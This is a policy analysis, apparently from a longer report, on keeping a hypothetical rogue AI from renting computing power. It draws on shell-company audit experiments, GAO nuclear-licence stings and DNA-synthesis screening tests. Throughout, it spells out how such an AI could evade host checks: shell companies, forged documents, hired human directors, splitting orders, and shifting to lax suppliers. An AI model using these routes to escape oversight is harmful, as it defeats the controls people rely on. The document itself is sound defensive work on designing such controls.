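Published test results can hide the problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of tools that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. When they assumed that attackers had hijacked only 2% of sessions, a detector that separated good sessions from bad ones fairly well raised twelve false alerts for every true one. Detecting a hijacked agent is different from detecting a rogue customer, but a test with many attacks makes either kind of detector look better than it would in use, and a rate of one rogue customer in 100,000 is far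 lower than 2%.

A host can reduce false alarms by checking flagged customers again. If another check were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, about ten honest customers would remain flagged for each rogue one, and one more such check would usually leave only the rogue one. But honest customers often fail different checks for the same reason. For example, a month-old company with a foreign director and no credit history may fail all of them.

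The host must also decide what to do while it is unsure. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. The host could also limit how much any new customer can rent. In the worked example, a cap of four chips per account would reduce the AI's capacity from 240 to 120, the same reduction as halving the miss rate, without requiring an alarm. However, every honest newcomer who wanted eight chips would have to wait.

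### Displacement between suppliers

In the model so far, the AI makes the same number of approaches whatever happens to it, but a determined customer would respond to refusal. Criminologists call this displacement, where a measure against crime moves it elsewhere instead of preventing it. Hamilton-Smith lists the six standard forms: offenders may change the time, the place, the method, the target or the type of crime, or a new offender may replace one the police have removed. For a rogue AI, a change of target would mean moving from careful hosts to lax or willing ones, and a change of method might mean hiring a human director after a host rejected a forged passport.

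The example is very sensitive to such moves. With 50 chips coming from willing suppliers, better screening and detection cut the AI's total by 200, to 90. If willing suppliers expanded to replace just 5% of that loss, they would add ten chips and bring the AI to its target of 100. Displacement can also run the other way. After sanctions close a willing host, the AI may put more effort into deceiving honest ones, and doubling its approaches to 200 a month would cancel the effect of halving the miss rate.

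Preventive measures don't always displace crime, and they can also reduce it near the places or targets they protect, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the instances where researchers had looked for it and diffusion in 27%. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* gives higher figures: 55% of studies that looked for displacement found it, and 90.9% of those that looked for diffusion did. It adds that a measure that displaces some crime can still succeed, because it may prevent more crime than it displaces.

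These studies give little reason for optimism about a rogue AI. They concern human offenders, who can give up and do something else, whereas an AI that has to pay for its own servers stops running if it stops finding them. Changes of target and method matter most here, and CREST notes that researchers know much less about them than about changes of place. The evidence on what criminals did after governments sanctioned their hosts is more relevant, and a section below covers it.

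### An adversary that learns

The formulas also assume a fixed miss rate, but the AI may learn from each refusal. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe security as a repeated weakest-link game in which attackers find the weakest point, defenders repair it, and attackers look for another. Operators of networks of hijacked computers concentrated on the most irresponsible internet providers and moved on only after a provider reformed or shut down. When British banks began to require a PIN for card purchases, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without the card present rose sharply as fraudsters adapted faster than the banks had foreseen.

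In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender who is moderately unsure which weakness is cheapest to exploit does best by protecting fewer points in advance and repairing others after attacks expose them. Attacks then succeed in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. This approach would suit a host that lost only a little rent to each bad customer, but it suits isolation less well because an AI that has one account for a few days can use it to open others. Böhme and Moore note that their model counts only the defender's losses and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

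Varian's analysis of attackers suggests who should pay for keeping up with a learning adversary. He compares each side's cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up. If it is higher, the defender has to make its greatest possible effort and the attacker still keeps up the pressure. A single host is likely to have the higher ratio, because it gains little from isolating a rogue AI, while the AI may have everything to gain from getting in. All suppliers and their customers together gain far more, which favours pooling the work, for instance by telling other hosts which documents a closed account had used. A shared list of this kind lowers the miss rate for the AI's next approaches, but a shared check that the AI has learned to pass raises the miss rate at every host that uses it.

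### Willing hosts that rent from unwitting ones

The table treats willing suppliers as a separate source that honest firms can't affect. But bulletproof hosts lease much of their capacity from legitimate providers, as the first section noted. Suppose the willing suppliers in the example rent all 300 of their chips from honest firms. If those firms halve their miss rate and cut service life from three months to one, and this works equally well against the willing hosts, the 300 chips fall to 50. Adding the AI's own 40 brings the total to 90, so screening and detection succeed in the case where they had seemed hopeless.

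The result changes if the willing hosts own even a few of their chips. If they own 30 and rent 270, the same improvements leave them with 75 chips and the AI with 115. With these numbers, they need to own only 12 for sanctions to become necessary again. A bulletproof host is also likely to be harder to catch than a rogue AI's shell company, because it has real staff, a trading history and an ordinary reason to rent many servers. The providers' miss rate for it may therefore fall by less than half.

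## Experiments that posed as risky customers

The miss rates in the previous section's example were invented, but researchers have measured something close to a real one for firms that sell shell companies. Starting around 2010, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman wrote to thousands of these firms under false names and recorded which ones offered a company without asking who the customer was. They later extended the experiments to banks and to customers whose names appear on sanctions lists. A rogue AI might buy a shell company (Larkfield could be one) before it approached a host, so the results matter for isolation whether or not cloud hosts behave the same way.

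### How the first round worked

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman wrote to 3,773 corporate service providers in 182 countries, firms that set up companies for clients and file the paperwork. Many countries don't license these firms, so no complete list exists, and the team found them through web searches. It sent 7,466 emails in the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant said he wanted to set up a company to pay less tax, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential, which are common reasons among honest customers too. He asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

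In the baseline version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. To suggest corruption, the team made him a resident of a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea who worked in government procurement. To suggest terrorist financing, it made him a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the baseline consultant and added a sentence that named FATF's identification rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Some American firms got a version that said the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforced the rule.

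The team assigned these versions to firms at random. Careful and careless firms were therefore about equally common in every group, so any difference in the replies too large to be due to chance had to come from the wording of the email.

Two people independently coded each reply, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. They coded a firm as compliant if it asked for a notarised or otherwise certified copy of a government photo ID, partly compliant if it asked for weaker identification, such as an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it offered the company without asking for any ID. They recorded refusals and silence separately. If a reply didn't mention documents, the team asked again. The team bought nothing and ended each exchange by saying that the consultant's needs had been met.

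### The shopping count

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8.7% of emails in the first round led to an offer to provide a company without asking for identification. Another 10.2% led to a request for uncertified identification, 9.7% to a request for a certified document and 10.5% to a refusal. About 60% got no answer. Among the firms that did answer, 22% asked for no identification.

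Whether 8.7% or 22% is the better estimate of the miss rate depends on why so many firms didn't reply. Some might have been suspicious. To find out, the team emailed the silent firms again under another name and asked only whether they were still in business and taking customers. About nine in ten ignored that email too, so suspicion didn't explain most of the silence. The miss rate is closer to 22% for a customer who can tell in advance which firms answer strangers.

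Findley and colleagues also expressed the result as a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company with no identification:

shopping count = 1 ÷ share of approaches that end in such an offer

A share of 5% gives a count of 20, and the first round's 8.7% gives a count between 11 and 12. At 8.7%, by the formula in the previous section, a customer who wrote to 20 firms at random would have an 84% chance of getting at least one offer.

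The count was above 25 in offshore centres, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2012 report gave a lower figure for rich countries, 7.8, apparently because it left out most of the American firms, which seldom replied to anyone. Tax havens usually have the opposite reputation. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no firm offered an anonymous company. In the United States, over 40% of the firms that replied offered one, and a sample of 1,722 firms sent only ten replies requesting certified documents. Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the laxest states.

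Differences between countries matter more to a rogue AI than the world average does, because these firms sell to foreigners by email. Strict practice in Jersey does nothing to stop an AI that emails a firm in Delaware instead. In this market, the weakest link was a large, rich country rather than a remote island.

The shopping count is for a customer with no documents. If an AI could forge a passport scan that satisfied every firm asking for uncertified identification, it would succeed in about 19% of approaches. If it also hired a person to claim to own the company and have his own passport certified, the strictest firms might serve it too, which would raise the share to nearly 29%. The remaining approaches would still fail because the firms refused or didn't answer emails.

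### Reactions to a suspicious customer

Under FATF's rules, firms must examine riskier customers more closely. The table shows the share of approaches that led to each outcome in the first round. The rows don't add up to 100%, mainly because the table leaves out requests for uncertified identification.

| Version of the email | Offer with no identification | Certified document required | Refusal | No reply |
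|---|---|---|---|---|
| International: baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| International: corruption profile | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| International: terrorism profile | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| International: FATF rule named | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| International: penalties mentioned | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| International: extra payment offered | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
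| United States: baseline | 11.1% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| United States: IRS named | 7.6% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 79.9% |

The corruption profile barely affected the consultant's chance of getting an anonymous company. More firms ignored him, but fewer asked for documents or refused, and the share offering a company without identification stayed the same. Among the firms that replied, 19% made that offer, compared with 16% for the baseline consultant. So the firms that ignored him because of the warning signs were mostly ones that would otherwise have asked for documents or turned him down.

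Firms were warier of customers who looked like terrorist financiers. The shopping count rose from 11.5 to 18.5, so such a customer had to write about 60% more emails. That is an obstacle for a person with limited time, but hardly one for software that can send hundreds of emails. One firm still offered this customer anonymous incorporation "for an extra $25".

### Telling firms about the rules

Many of these firms may not have known what the rules required. In a follow-up survey reported in *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), roughly 70% of firms were unaware of the international standards. If ignorance caused the lax checks, quoting the rules should have led more firms to ask for documents, but naming FATF's rule made no significant difference across the international sample. Mentioning penalties didn't significantly reduce offers that required no identification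 either. The test has a weakness, because the consultant quoted the rule while still asking for confidentiality, which a firm could have taken as an invitation to break the rule.

Results by type of country suggest that threats of penalties can deter careful firms without deterring careless ones. When the email mentioned penalties, the share of firms in tax havens that asked for certified documents fell from 40% to 24%, and more firms did not reply. The share that offered a company without requiring identification was about 4% whether or not the email mentioned penalties.

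The offer of extra money also had a smaller effect than the 2012 report's summary suggests. Findley and colleagues write there that demands for certified documents fell precipitously. Those demands fell from 18.9% to 14.2% of approaches, which is statistically significant. But the share of approaches in which firms offered a company without asking for any identification fell too, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though that drop could be chance. Some firms may have relaxed their document requirements in return for the money, but the bribe did not make an anonymous company easier to get.

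The message about the IRS had the clearest effect. In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the experiment for the research network EGAP, Zimmerman says that associating the rules with the IRS significantly increased compliance in the United States. Her table shows no such increase, since firms required certified documents in 0.4% of cases with or without the message, and refusals went down. Offers with no identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, but the largest change was in the share of firms that didn't reply, which rose from 72.6% to 79.9%. Among the firms that still replied, 38% asked for no identification, compared with 43% without the message. In a shorter article on the experiment, Findley and colleagues more accurately describe the effect as a reduction in non-compliance.

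A firm that doesn't reply keeps the customer from getting a company just as a refusal would, so the effect is useful for isolation. It raised the American shopping count from 9 to about 13. It also suggests that firms respond to an enforcer they know and fear, since mentioning FATF, which few of them had reason to think about, had no such effect. But a real criminal would not mention the IRS. If the IRS itself wrote to these firms, the effect might be larger, or firms might change how they treat all customers instead of avoiding one odd one.

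### The repeat ten years later

Governments tightened their rules on company ownership considerably after the first round. The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, making about 5,400 approaches to firms from a larger pool. The share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, so the average number of approaches needed to get such an offer fell from about 11 to 10. The share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%.

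Findley and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the decline, because the two rounds approached different pools of firms. The later search was more thorough and may have brought in more firms that serve only domestic customers. Some firms had also closed between the rounds, including Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak, and others had opened. The safer conclusion is that ten years of new rules produced no visible improvement.

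One possible reason is that much of the reform consisted of public registers of beneficial owners with unverified entries. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Such registers give a firm no reason to ask for a passport, so they could spread without affecting the experiment's results. They also wouldn't hinder a rogue AI, which could enter any name.

Laws do seem to matter when researchers compare countries at a single point in time. Findley, Gullo and colleagues used a dataset that scores the regulation of illicit finance in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. They compared the 2010 scores with firms' compliance in the first round, leaving out jurisdictions with fewer than ten replies. The scores accounted for only 17% of the variation in compliance between jurisdictions (r² = 0.17), though the paper calls this relatively strong. The United States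 was the largest exception among the major jurisdictions, with much laxer firms than its laws would suggest. Allred and colleagues found that FATF's own country evaluations explained even less, under 4% of the variation in firms' compliance on company ownership and almost none on two related rules.

A correlation across countries can't establish that the laws caused the compliance. Offshore centres had passed stricter laws under foreign pressure, and the same pressure may have led them to supervise firms more closely. The 2012 report gives some support to supervision as the cause, because several countries that regulated these firms had near-perfect records of asking for identity documents. If supervision was the cause, extending KYC rules to cloud providers would achieve little unless somebody also checked that the providers followed them.

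### Banks, risk and reward

Corporate service providers are often tiny, unsupervised businesses, so their indifference might be poor evidence of how larger suppliers behave. Banks are a harder test because they employ compliance staff and can face fines of billions of dollars for serving the wrong customers.

When Findley, Nielson and Sharman approached banks, they dropped the invented consultants because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. Instead, they set up real companies and had research assistants write under their own names to ask for accounts (*Behavioral Institutionalism*, 2021). They registered the companies in places that would signal different risks. Australia and New Zealand were the baseline, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested a tax haven, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, and Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. Some emails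 also contained a sentence about the rules or a demand that the owner remain secret. To vary the potential reward to the bank, the researchers gave the business's recent turnover as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

The assistants made 15,563 approaches to about 5,000 banks and got replies to 22.7% of them. Most of the warning signs made little difference, although the 116 scholars of international political economy whom the team asked to predict the results had expected banks to react strongly to risk. The demand for secrecy and the link to Pakistan led more banks to refuse, but not to ask for proof of identity. Turnover had no significant effect. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad?* summarises the published study as finding that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. About 7,000 intermediary firms that arrange accounts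 for clients, approached in the same way, were even less sensitive to risk.

The banks' indifference to money counts against the idea that they knowingly accept risky customers for profit. A bank doing that should have been keener on a customer with 60 times the turnover. The team attributes the indifference to scripts, the standard procedures by which large organisations give the same response to every enquiry of a given type. Under such a procedure, a clerk sends every company the same form and never has to decide whether a particular one looks dangerous.

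However, emails only show the start of the process. A bank may send everyone the same list of documents and assess the risk once they arrive. The reported results can't exclude this, so they are better evidence of how banks treat enquiries than of which accounts they open.

About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*. A bank that sent such a reply might accept the passport of an employee or agent. Larkfield's hired director could pass that check without pretending to own the company.

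### Sanctioned names

The profiles in these experiments only suggested risk, and a firm could reasonably argue that most people from Uzbekistan are honest. The team therefore tested firms with customers whom many of them had a legal duty to turn away. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) used the names of six Russian officials, changing only the middle initial. The officials were under sanctions through the Magnitsky laws, named after a Russian lawyer who died in custody in 2009. Every result on the first page of a Google search for each name mentioned the Magnitsky case or the sanctions. The team used these names to ask law firms, accountants and incorporation services for shell companies and bank accounts, and sent equivalent requests under innocuous names.

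The first round ran from November 2019 to December 2020, and the second took place in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The relevant law did not change between the rounds. The team also wrote to firms in countries without Magnitsky laws. These firms had to identify their customers but had no duty to exclude these officials.

| Firms approached | No reply: innocuous name | No reply: sanctioned name | No identification required: innocuous name | No identification required: sanctioned name |
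|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the law, 2019–20 | 75.6% | 77.5% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Countries with the law, May 2022 | 68.1% | 84.5% | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| Countries without the law, 2019–20 | 62.8% | 64.0% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| Countries without the law, May 2022 | 63.0% | 77.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

In 2019–20, a sanctioned official was about as likely to get an anonymous company or account as a stranger from New Zealand. By May 2022, firms in countries with a sanctions law were less than half as likely to answer him or to offer him service without identification. Firms elsewhere also avoided him, though no such law required it. The team concludes that the war changed firms' behaviour more than the law did. They think publicity and concern for reputation were probably the reason, but couldn't confirm this from the experiment.

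It also concludes that the effect was stronger where the law existed, but the evidence for this is weak. In May 2022, the sanctioned names reduced replies by 16 percentage points in countries with the law and 14 elsewhere. After subtracting the small differences that already existed in 2019–20, the names increased non-replies by 14.4 points with the law and 13.2 without it, and reduced offers that required no identification by about four points in both groups. The fall in these offers is statistically significant only in the countries with the law, but the team also sent more emails there, which makes an effect of the same size easier to detect.

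UT Austin's *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023) has an optimistic title. It fairly describes how sanctioned customers fared compared with innocuous ones in 2022, but the sanctioned official's own prospects hardly changed in countries with the law. In 2019–20, 4.2% of his emails, or about one in 24, led to an offer that required no identification. In 2022 the figure was 3.3%, or about one in 30, and with so few such offers (10 and 19) the difference could easily be chance. The gap widened largely because firms became more accommodating to innocuous names. If something unrelated to the war made all customers likelier to get an offer in 2022, then sanctions kept the official from sharing that gain.

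Almost all of the effect came from firms that stopped replying. In countries with the law, about one in five of the firms that replied to a sanctioned name in 2022 still asked for no identification, a share similar to that among firms that replied to an innocuous name.

These sanctions applied to customers, so the experiment tests a form of screening, in which a supplier compares a name with a list. It does not test sanctions on suppliers. The conditions were favourable because the customer used his own name, while an official trying to hide would have used somebody else's. A rogue AI would have no reason to use a listed name, and if one of its companies were listed, it could form another.

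Whether suppliers themselves risk punishment may matter more. *Bypassing Sanctions*, a 2025 paper on how sanctioned individuals move money, recommends stronger secondary sanctions, which punish the financial firms that serve such people. The paper also finds a pattern consistent with people using offshore accounts they had opened earlier for other purposes, such as tax evasion. It suggests that enforcement may be stricter when someone opens a new account than when they move money into an old one. An AI that had opened its accounts before anyone was looking for it could benefit from the same gap.

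### What the replies show about negligence

The invented consultants could not have produced a certified passport, so a firm that insisted on one would have ended the sale. If reasonable care means meeting FATF's standard, a firm that offered the company without asking for identification was negligent at best. In the United States and other countries that didn't license these firms, local law may have required less of them.

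Some firms went beyond negligence and were wilfully blind or willing suppliers. An American provider told the customer with the terrorism profile that his stated purpose could well be a front, then said it would not consider such work for less than $5,000 a month and invited a serious proposal. In the later experiment, some firms were prepared to help sanctioned officials evade the rules. The coding groups any of these firms that asked for no identification with firms that never thought about the matter.

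So the 8.7% can't be divided into firms that better checks would reform and firms that only punishment would. Offering extra payment didn't increase the number of anonymous offers, though it should have if many firms were selling anonymity for profit. This evidence is weak, because a firm that already asks for no identification has no requirement left to relax, but it is more consistent with indifference than with willingness.

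The experiments also measured offers made by email rather than completed sales, though the evidence on this point is fairly reassuring. In an earlier study, Sharman followed 45 firms to the last step before purchase and bought three companies in his own name. According to Allred and colleagues, no firm changed its demands along the way. Sharman recounts in Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* that a radio journalist who repeated the exercise in 2012 had to prove his identity to a firm in Belize but not to one in Delaware. The experiments may understate the problem, because they reached firms with a public website and missed those that avoid attention.

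### Cloud hosts

None of these experiments included cloud hosts, and the percentages probably don't apply to them. Most of the emails in the experiments got no reply, but many hosts sell through an automatic sign-up form, so their customers rarely have that problem. This would make the rate among firms that replied a more relevant starting point than the rate among all approaches. However, a host can lose money to a customer who doesn't pay, so it has a reason to check the payment card, though the card may reveal little about who controls the company.

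A host also serves Larkfield every day and can observe its hardware use, complaints and payments. A seller of shell companies mostly lacks this opportunity, because it may never hear from the customer again after filing the paperwork. The email experiments measured only acceptance at the start, so they provide a rough miss rate for one industry but don't estimate how long a customer would keep its service in any industry.

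The finding most likely to apply to hosts is the weak reaction to risk, because it appeared in both small unregulated firms and large regulated banks. If hosts behave similarly, a rule requiring them to look harder at suspicious customers will do little, since staff following a script won't treat Larkfield differently however odd it looks. A requirement for every customer above a certain size, or a cap on what any new account can rent, doesn't depend on staff judging who is suspicious. Either would inconvenience more honest customers, but a regulator could test whether hosts applied it by posing as a customer, as Findley and his colleagues did.

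## Covert test purchases of controlled goods

The email experiments with sellers of shell companies ended once a seller made an offer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, went further and had radioactive material delivered to a company that existed only on paper. In reports published in 2007, 2016 and 2022, it described three undercover tests of the controls on such material.

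Hospitals and construction firms use radioactive material, but a terrorist could put it in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives. An international scale ranks quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. A category 3 quantity is enough to cause permanent injury, and category 2 starts at ten times that amount. In the United States a buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over licensing, so a public authority examines the customer before any seller does.

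### Three rounds of tests

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes the first test. Investigators invented two companies and applied to NRC for one licence and to a state for the other. NRC sent a licence within four weeks without visiting the company. The state's examiner said she would inspect the premises first, so the investigators, who had no premises, withdrew that application. They then altered the NRC licence to raise the permitted quantity and showed it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered twice as many machines as the investigators had asked for, with a discount. Together the orders would have reached category 3.

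The NRC's guidance mentioned site visits but let examiners skip them if they saw nothing suspicious. The state visited every new applicant. Banks and sellers of shell companies also reacted weakly to warning signs, so checks that depend on someone becoming suspicious look unreliable in this market too.

The NRC suspended its licensing programme when it learned of the result. In 2008 it dropped the presumption that applicants act in good faith and told its examiners to visit every applicant they did not already know. By 2013 it had also built databases that track category 1 and 2 material and let sellers confirm a buyer's licence. Sellers must confirm the licence for those two categories but may accept a copy of it for category 3.

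For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three companies in empty rented premises that they expected any careful visitor to reject. Two authorities refused a licence after visiting. The third authority's official accepted the company's assurances and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. One vendor then agreed to sell on the basis of the genuine licence, and another on the basis of an altered copy. Together the two orders reached category 2. In NRC's public reply, its health physicist White (2016) stressed that GAO had obtained a licence in only one of three attempts.

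The NRC's reviews had not identified the weak authority. The authority that granted the licence had satisfactory marks in every area at its latest review, while one that refused had recently been under special oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. Auditing only cloud hosts' written KYC procedures could mislead a regulator in the same way.

For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO investigators showed vendors forged licences instead of applying for real ones. Two US vendors each shipped a category 3 quantity, and the investigators refused the parcels on delivery so that the material never left the shipper's control. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that GAO used five shell companies in four states and that a third order failed because somebody recognised the licence as fraudulent. That order probably went to the foreign vendor that, according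 to GAO, asked the state authority about the licence. The authority alerted the FBI. No US rule required the vendor to ask, and GAO notes that asking was against the vendor's financial interest.

| Report | Licence applications | Licences granted | Sellers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | 1 (investigators withdrew the other) | 2 agreed to sell |
| 2016 | 3 | 1 | 2 agreed to sell |
| 2022 | None (forged licences) | None | 2 shipped, 1 checked and refused |

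### Whether site visits and verification worked

Site visits probably helped. In 2007 the prospect of one was enough to end an application, and in 2016 visits stopped two out of three applications. But three visits are far too few to estimate how often visits miss a fraudulent applicant. One miss in three is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. A fraudster who furnished the office would also do better than investigators who were trying to fail.

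The 2022 result shows what sellers do when a copy is enough. It can't show that compulsory verification failed, because GAO bought only category 3 material, for which verification was optional. The one seller known to have called the authority caught the forgery, which is encouraging but is a single case. GAO also says a restricted version of its report contains information that, if nobody acted on it, could weaken the verification rule NRC was planning.

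Verification would not have stopped every sale in the series either. The first vendor in 2016 saw a genuine licence, which the authority would have confirmed if called. Verification catches forged and altered licences, while a site visit is meant to stop a fictitious company from getting a genuine one, so a system needs both checks.

NRC never extended compulsory verification to category 3. Its staff drafted a rule, but the commissioners tied 2–2 in March 2024, according to GAO. The Federal Register (2024) announced the end of the rulemaking the following month. GAO records that by March 2026 NRC had taken no further action and had put off until 2027 completing its work on licences that are harder to forge. NRC did tighten the visits. Since 2019 its guidance has required regulators to meet every unknown applicant in person.

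NRC defended its slow pace by objecting that GAO had considered the damage a dirty bomb could do but not how likely an attack was. GAO replied by pointing to the cost of accidents, such as one at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million. The same dispute would arise over any licence for computing, since nobody can say how likely a rogue AI is to apply for one.

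In May 2026 NRC proposed lighter checks on firms obtaining portable gauges, apparently the kind of machine in the 2007 test. Firms would register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the rules, instead of having an individual application approved (NRC (2026)).

### Gene-synthesis companies that screen for themselves

Companies that make DNA to order had no such authority to rely on when researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested their safeguards. Many compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and some also check the customer. US guidance recommended both checks, but no US law required either for the pieces of DNA in the test.

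Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) report in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that they approached 38 providers with disguised orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus, and in some cases also of the toxin ricin. The customer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology and gave the address of an organisation without a laboratory. Esvelt (2024) told the Senate that the FBI had approved the test. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the tests examined practices of October 2023.

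Of the 38 providers, 36 shipped. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. That provider had noticed the ricin but sent the influenza DNA without comment.

The test could not distinguish a provider that failed to recognise the DNA from one that recognised it and shipped anyway, so the 95% shipping rate doesn't show how often screening software missed an order. Several members of the industry's screening consortium, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), later told the researchers that they had recognised the DNA but shipped it because each piece was legal and harmless on its own. They also said that they could not see what a customer ordered elsewhere, and that demanding authorisation would drive customers to less careful competitors.

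Better detection alone would have changed nothing at those firms, because they already knew what they were selling. They did not find out who wanted it, which comes close to wilful blindness, although they may have had no particular doubts about this customer. They lacked a duty to ask, and sanctions on suppliers would be a poor substitute for one, because they would have to apply to nearly every firm in the test, including those that had been screening voluntarily for years.

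The researchers later retested eight US firms outside the consortium, this time without disguising the orders. Law enforcement was due to have spoken to the firms several weeks earlier, but the researchers had only been told to expect those conversations, so some firms may never have been warned. All eight shipped, and none verified the customer's identity, asked for authorisation or reported the order.

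The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) reports in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that specialists hotly debated the MIT study's method, but that several unpublished studies involving industry and government supported the general finding that screening was inadequate. In 2025, IFP staff had a short piece of the Ebola virus genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions.

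### Rules and further tests since 2025

Edison and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that legal duties change behaviour. After France publicised its regulation of certain pieces of DNA in 2024, more providers serving French researchers adopted screening tools, including some that had previously declined free ones. The paper gives no figures for this increase, and a provider that adopts a tool may still fill a bad order. The French rule would not have covered the orders in the MIT test.

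The earlier US federal framework let DNA synthesis providers attest to their own compliance. *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), attributes gaps to this self-attestation and recommends audits and covert tests of how providers handle both orders and customers. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, also recommended tests by trusted third parties when the government set out to revise the framework. It had planned a test for 2024 and 2025, *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, with several kinds of customer and several levels of biological risk. Varying customer type and risk level separately could show whether providers consider who is ordering as well as what DNA is ordered.

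A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every gene synthesis provider that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial testing, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In GEN's *Open Letter*, published on 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. IFP wrote the next day that governments had not yet put such mandates into effect.

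### A licence before the sale or a check by the seller

The two sets of tests can't be ranked by their success rates, because GAO ran very few tests and designed its 2016 companies to look unconvincing, while the DNA orders were disguised. The reasons for the failures are more informative than the rates.

A DNA provider that asks too many questions may lose the order to a competitor, whereas a licensing authority loses no business when it refuses an applicant. The authority also gives sellers somebody to call. The foreign vendor's call to query GAO's licence set off an FBI inquiry. In the DNA retest, nobody reported anything, so a customer who failed at one firm could have tried the next at no risk.

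IFP argues that one lax DNA provider need not undo the work of the rest, because some customers will not try to place a dangerous order if they can't tell which providers screen and a flagged order may start an investigation. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars carried it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. But in IFP's own model, screening by a small minority of DNA providers achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly only above 50–60% coverage. IFP recommends at least 80%. The argument applies to isolating a rogue AI if the AI fears exposure, hosts report suspicious customers, and other hosts act on the reports.

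Licensing has the weakness of any shared check. If an authority wrongly licenses a fictitious company, verification will reassure every seller the company approaches.

Neither system added up purchases from different sellers. GAO reached a category 2 quantity by combining category 3 orders, which nobody tracked, and each DNA provider saw only the orders it received. Edison and colleagues propose that buyers register, that sellers verify the registration automatically, and that a shared system track orders across companies and borders.

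### Servers and chips

If a government required a licence for any purchase of more than eight chips but kept no register of smaller purchases, a rogue AI that needed 100 could get them in 13 orders. With a register and compulsory verification, Larkfield would need a licence, and a site visit would force it to rent an office and find people to be there. GAO's investigators could do that themselves, but an AI would have to hire somebody for each attempt, so visits would limit how many times it could try even if officials were sometimes fooled.

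Visits are practical for radioactive material because there are only about 2,700 NRC licensees and 20,000 state licensees. A large cloud provider has far more customers than that, so it would have to reserve visits for big orders. Remote checks are cheaper. IFP cites a study in which an AI-assisted review of a DNA customer cost $1.18, compared with $14.04 for a human review, and was at least as accurate. But reviewers of DNA customers can look up publications and university posts, which an honest three-week-old start-up buying cloud computing may not have.

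A server order also reveals less about its purpose than a DNA order. IFP argues that DNA is unusually easy to screen because the sequence can show that somebody is ordering part of a dangerous virus, while an order for ordinary laboratory equipment reveals little about how it will be used. Chips are like laboratory equipment in this respect, so a host would have to rely much more on knowing the customer.

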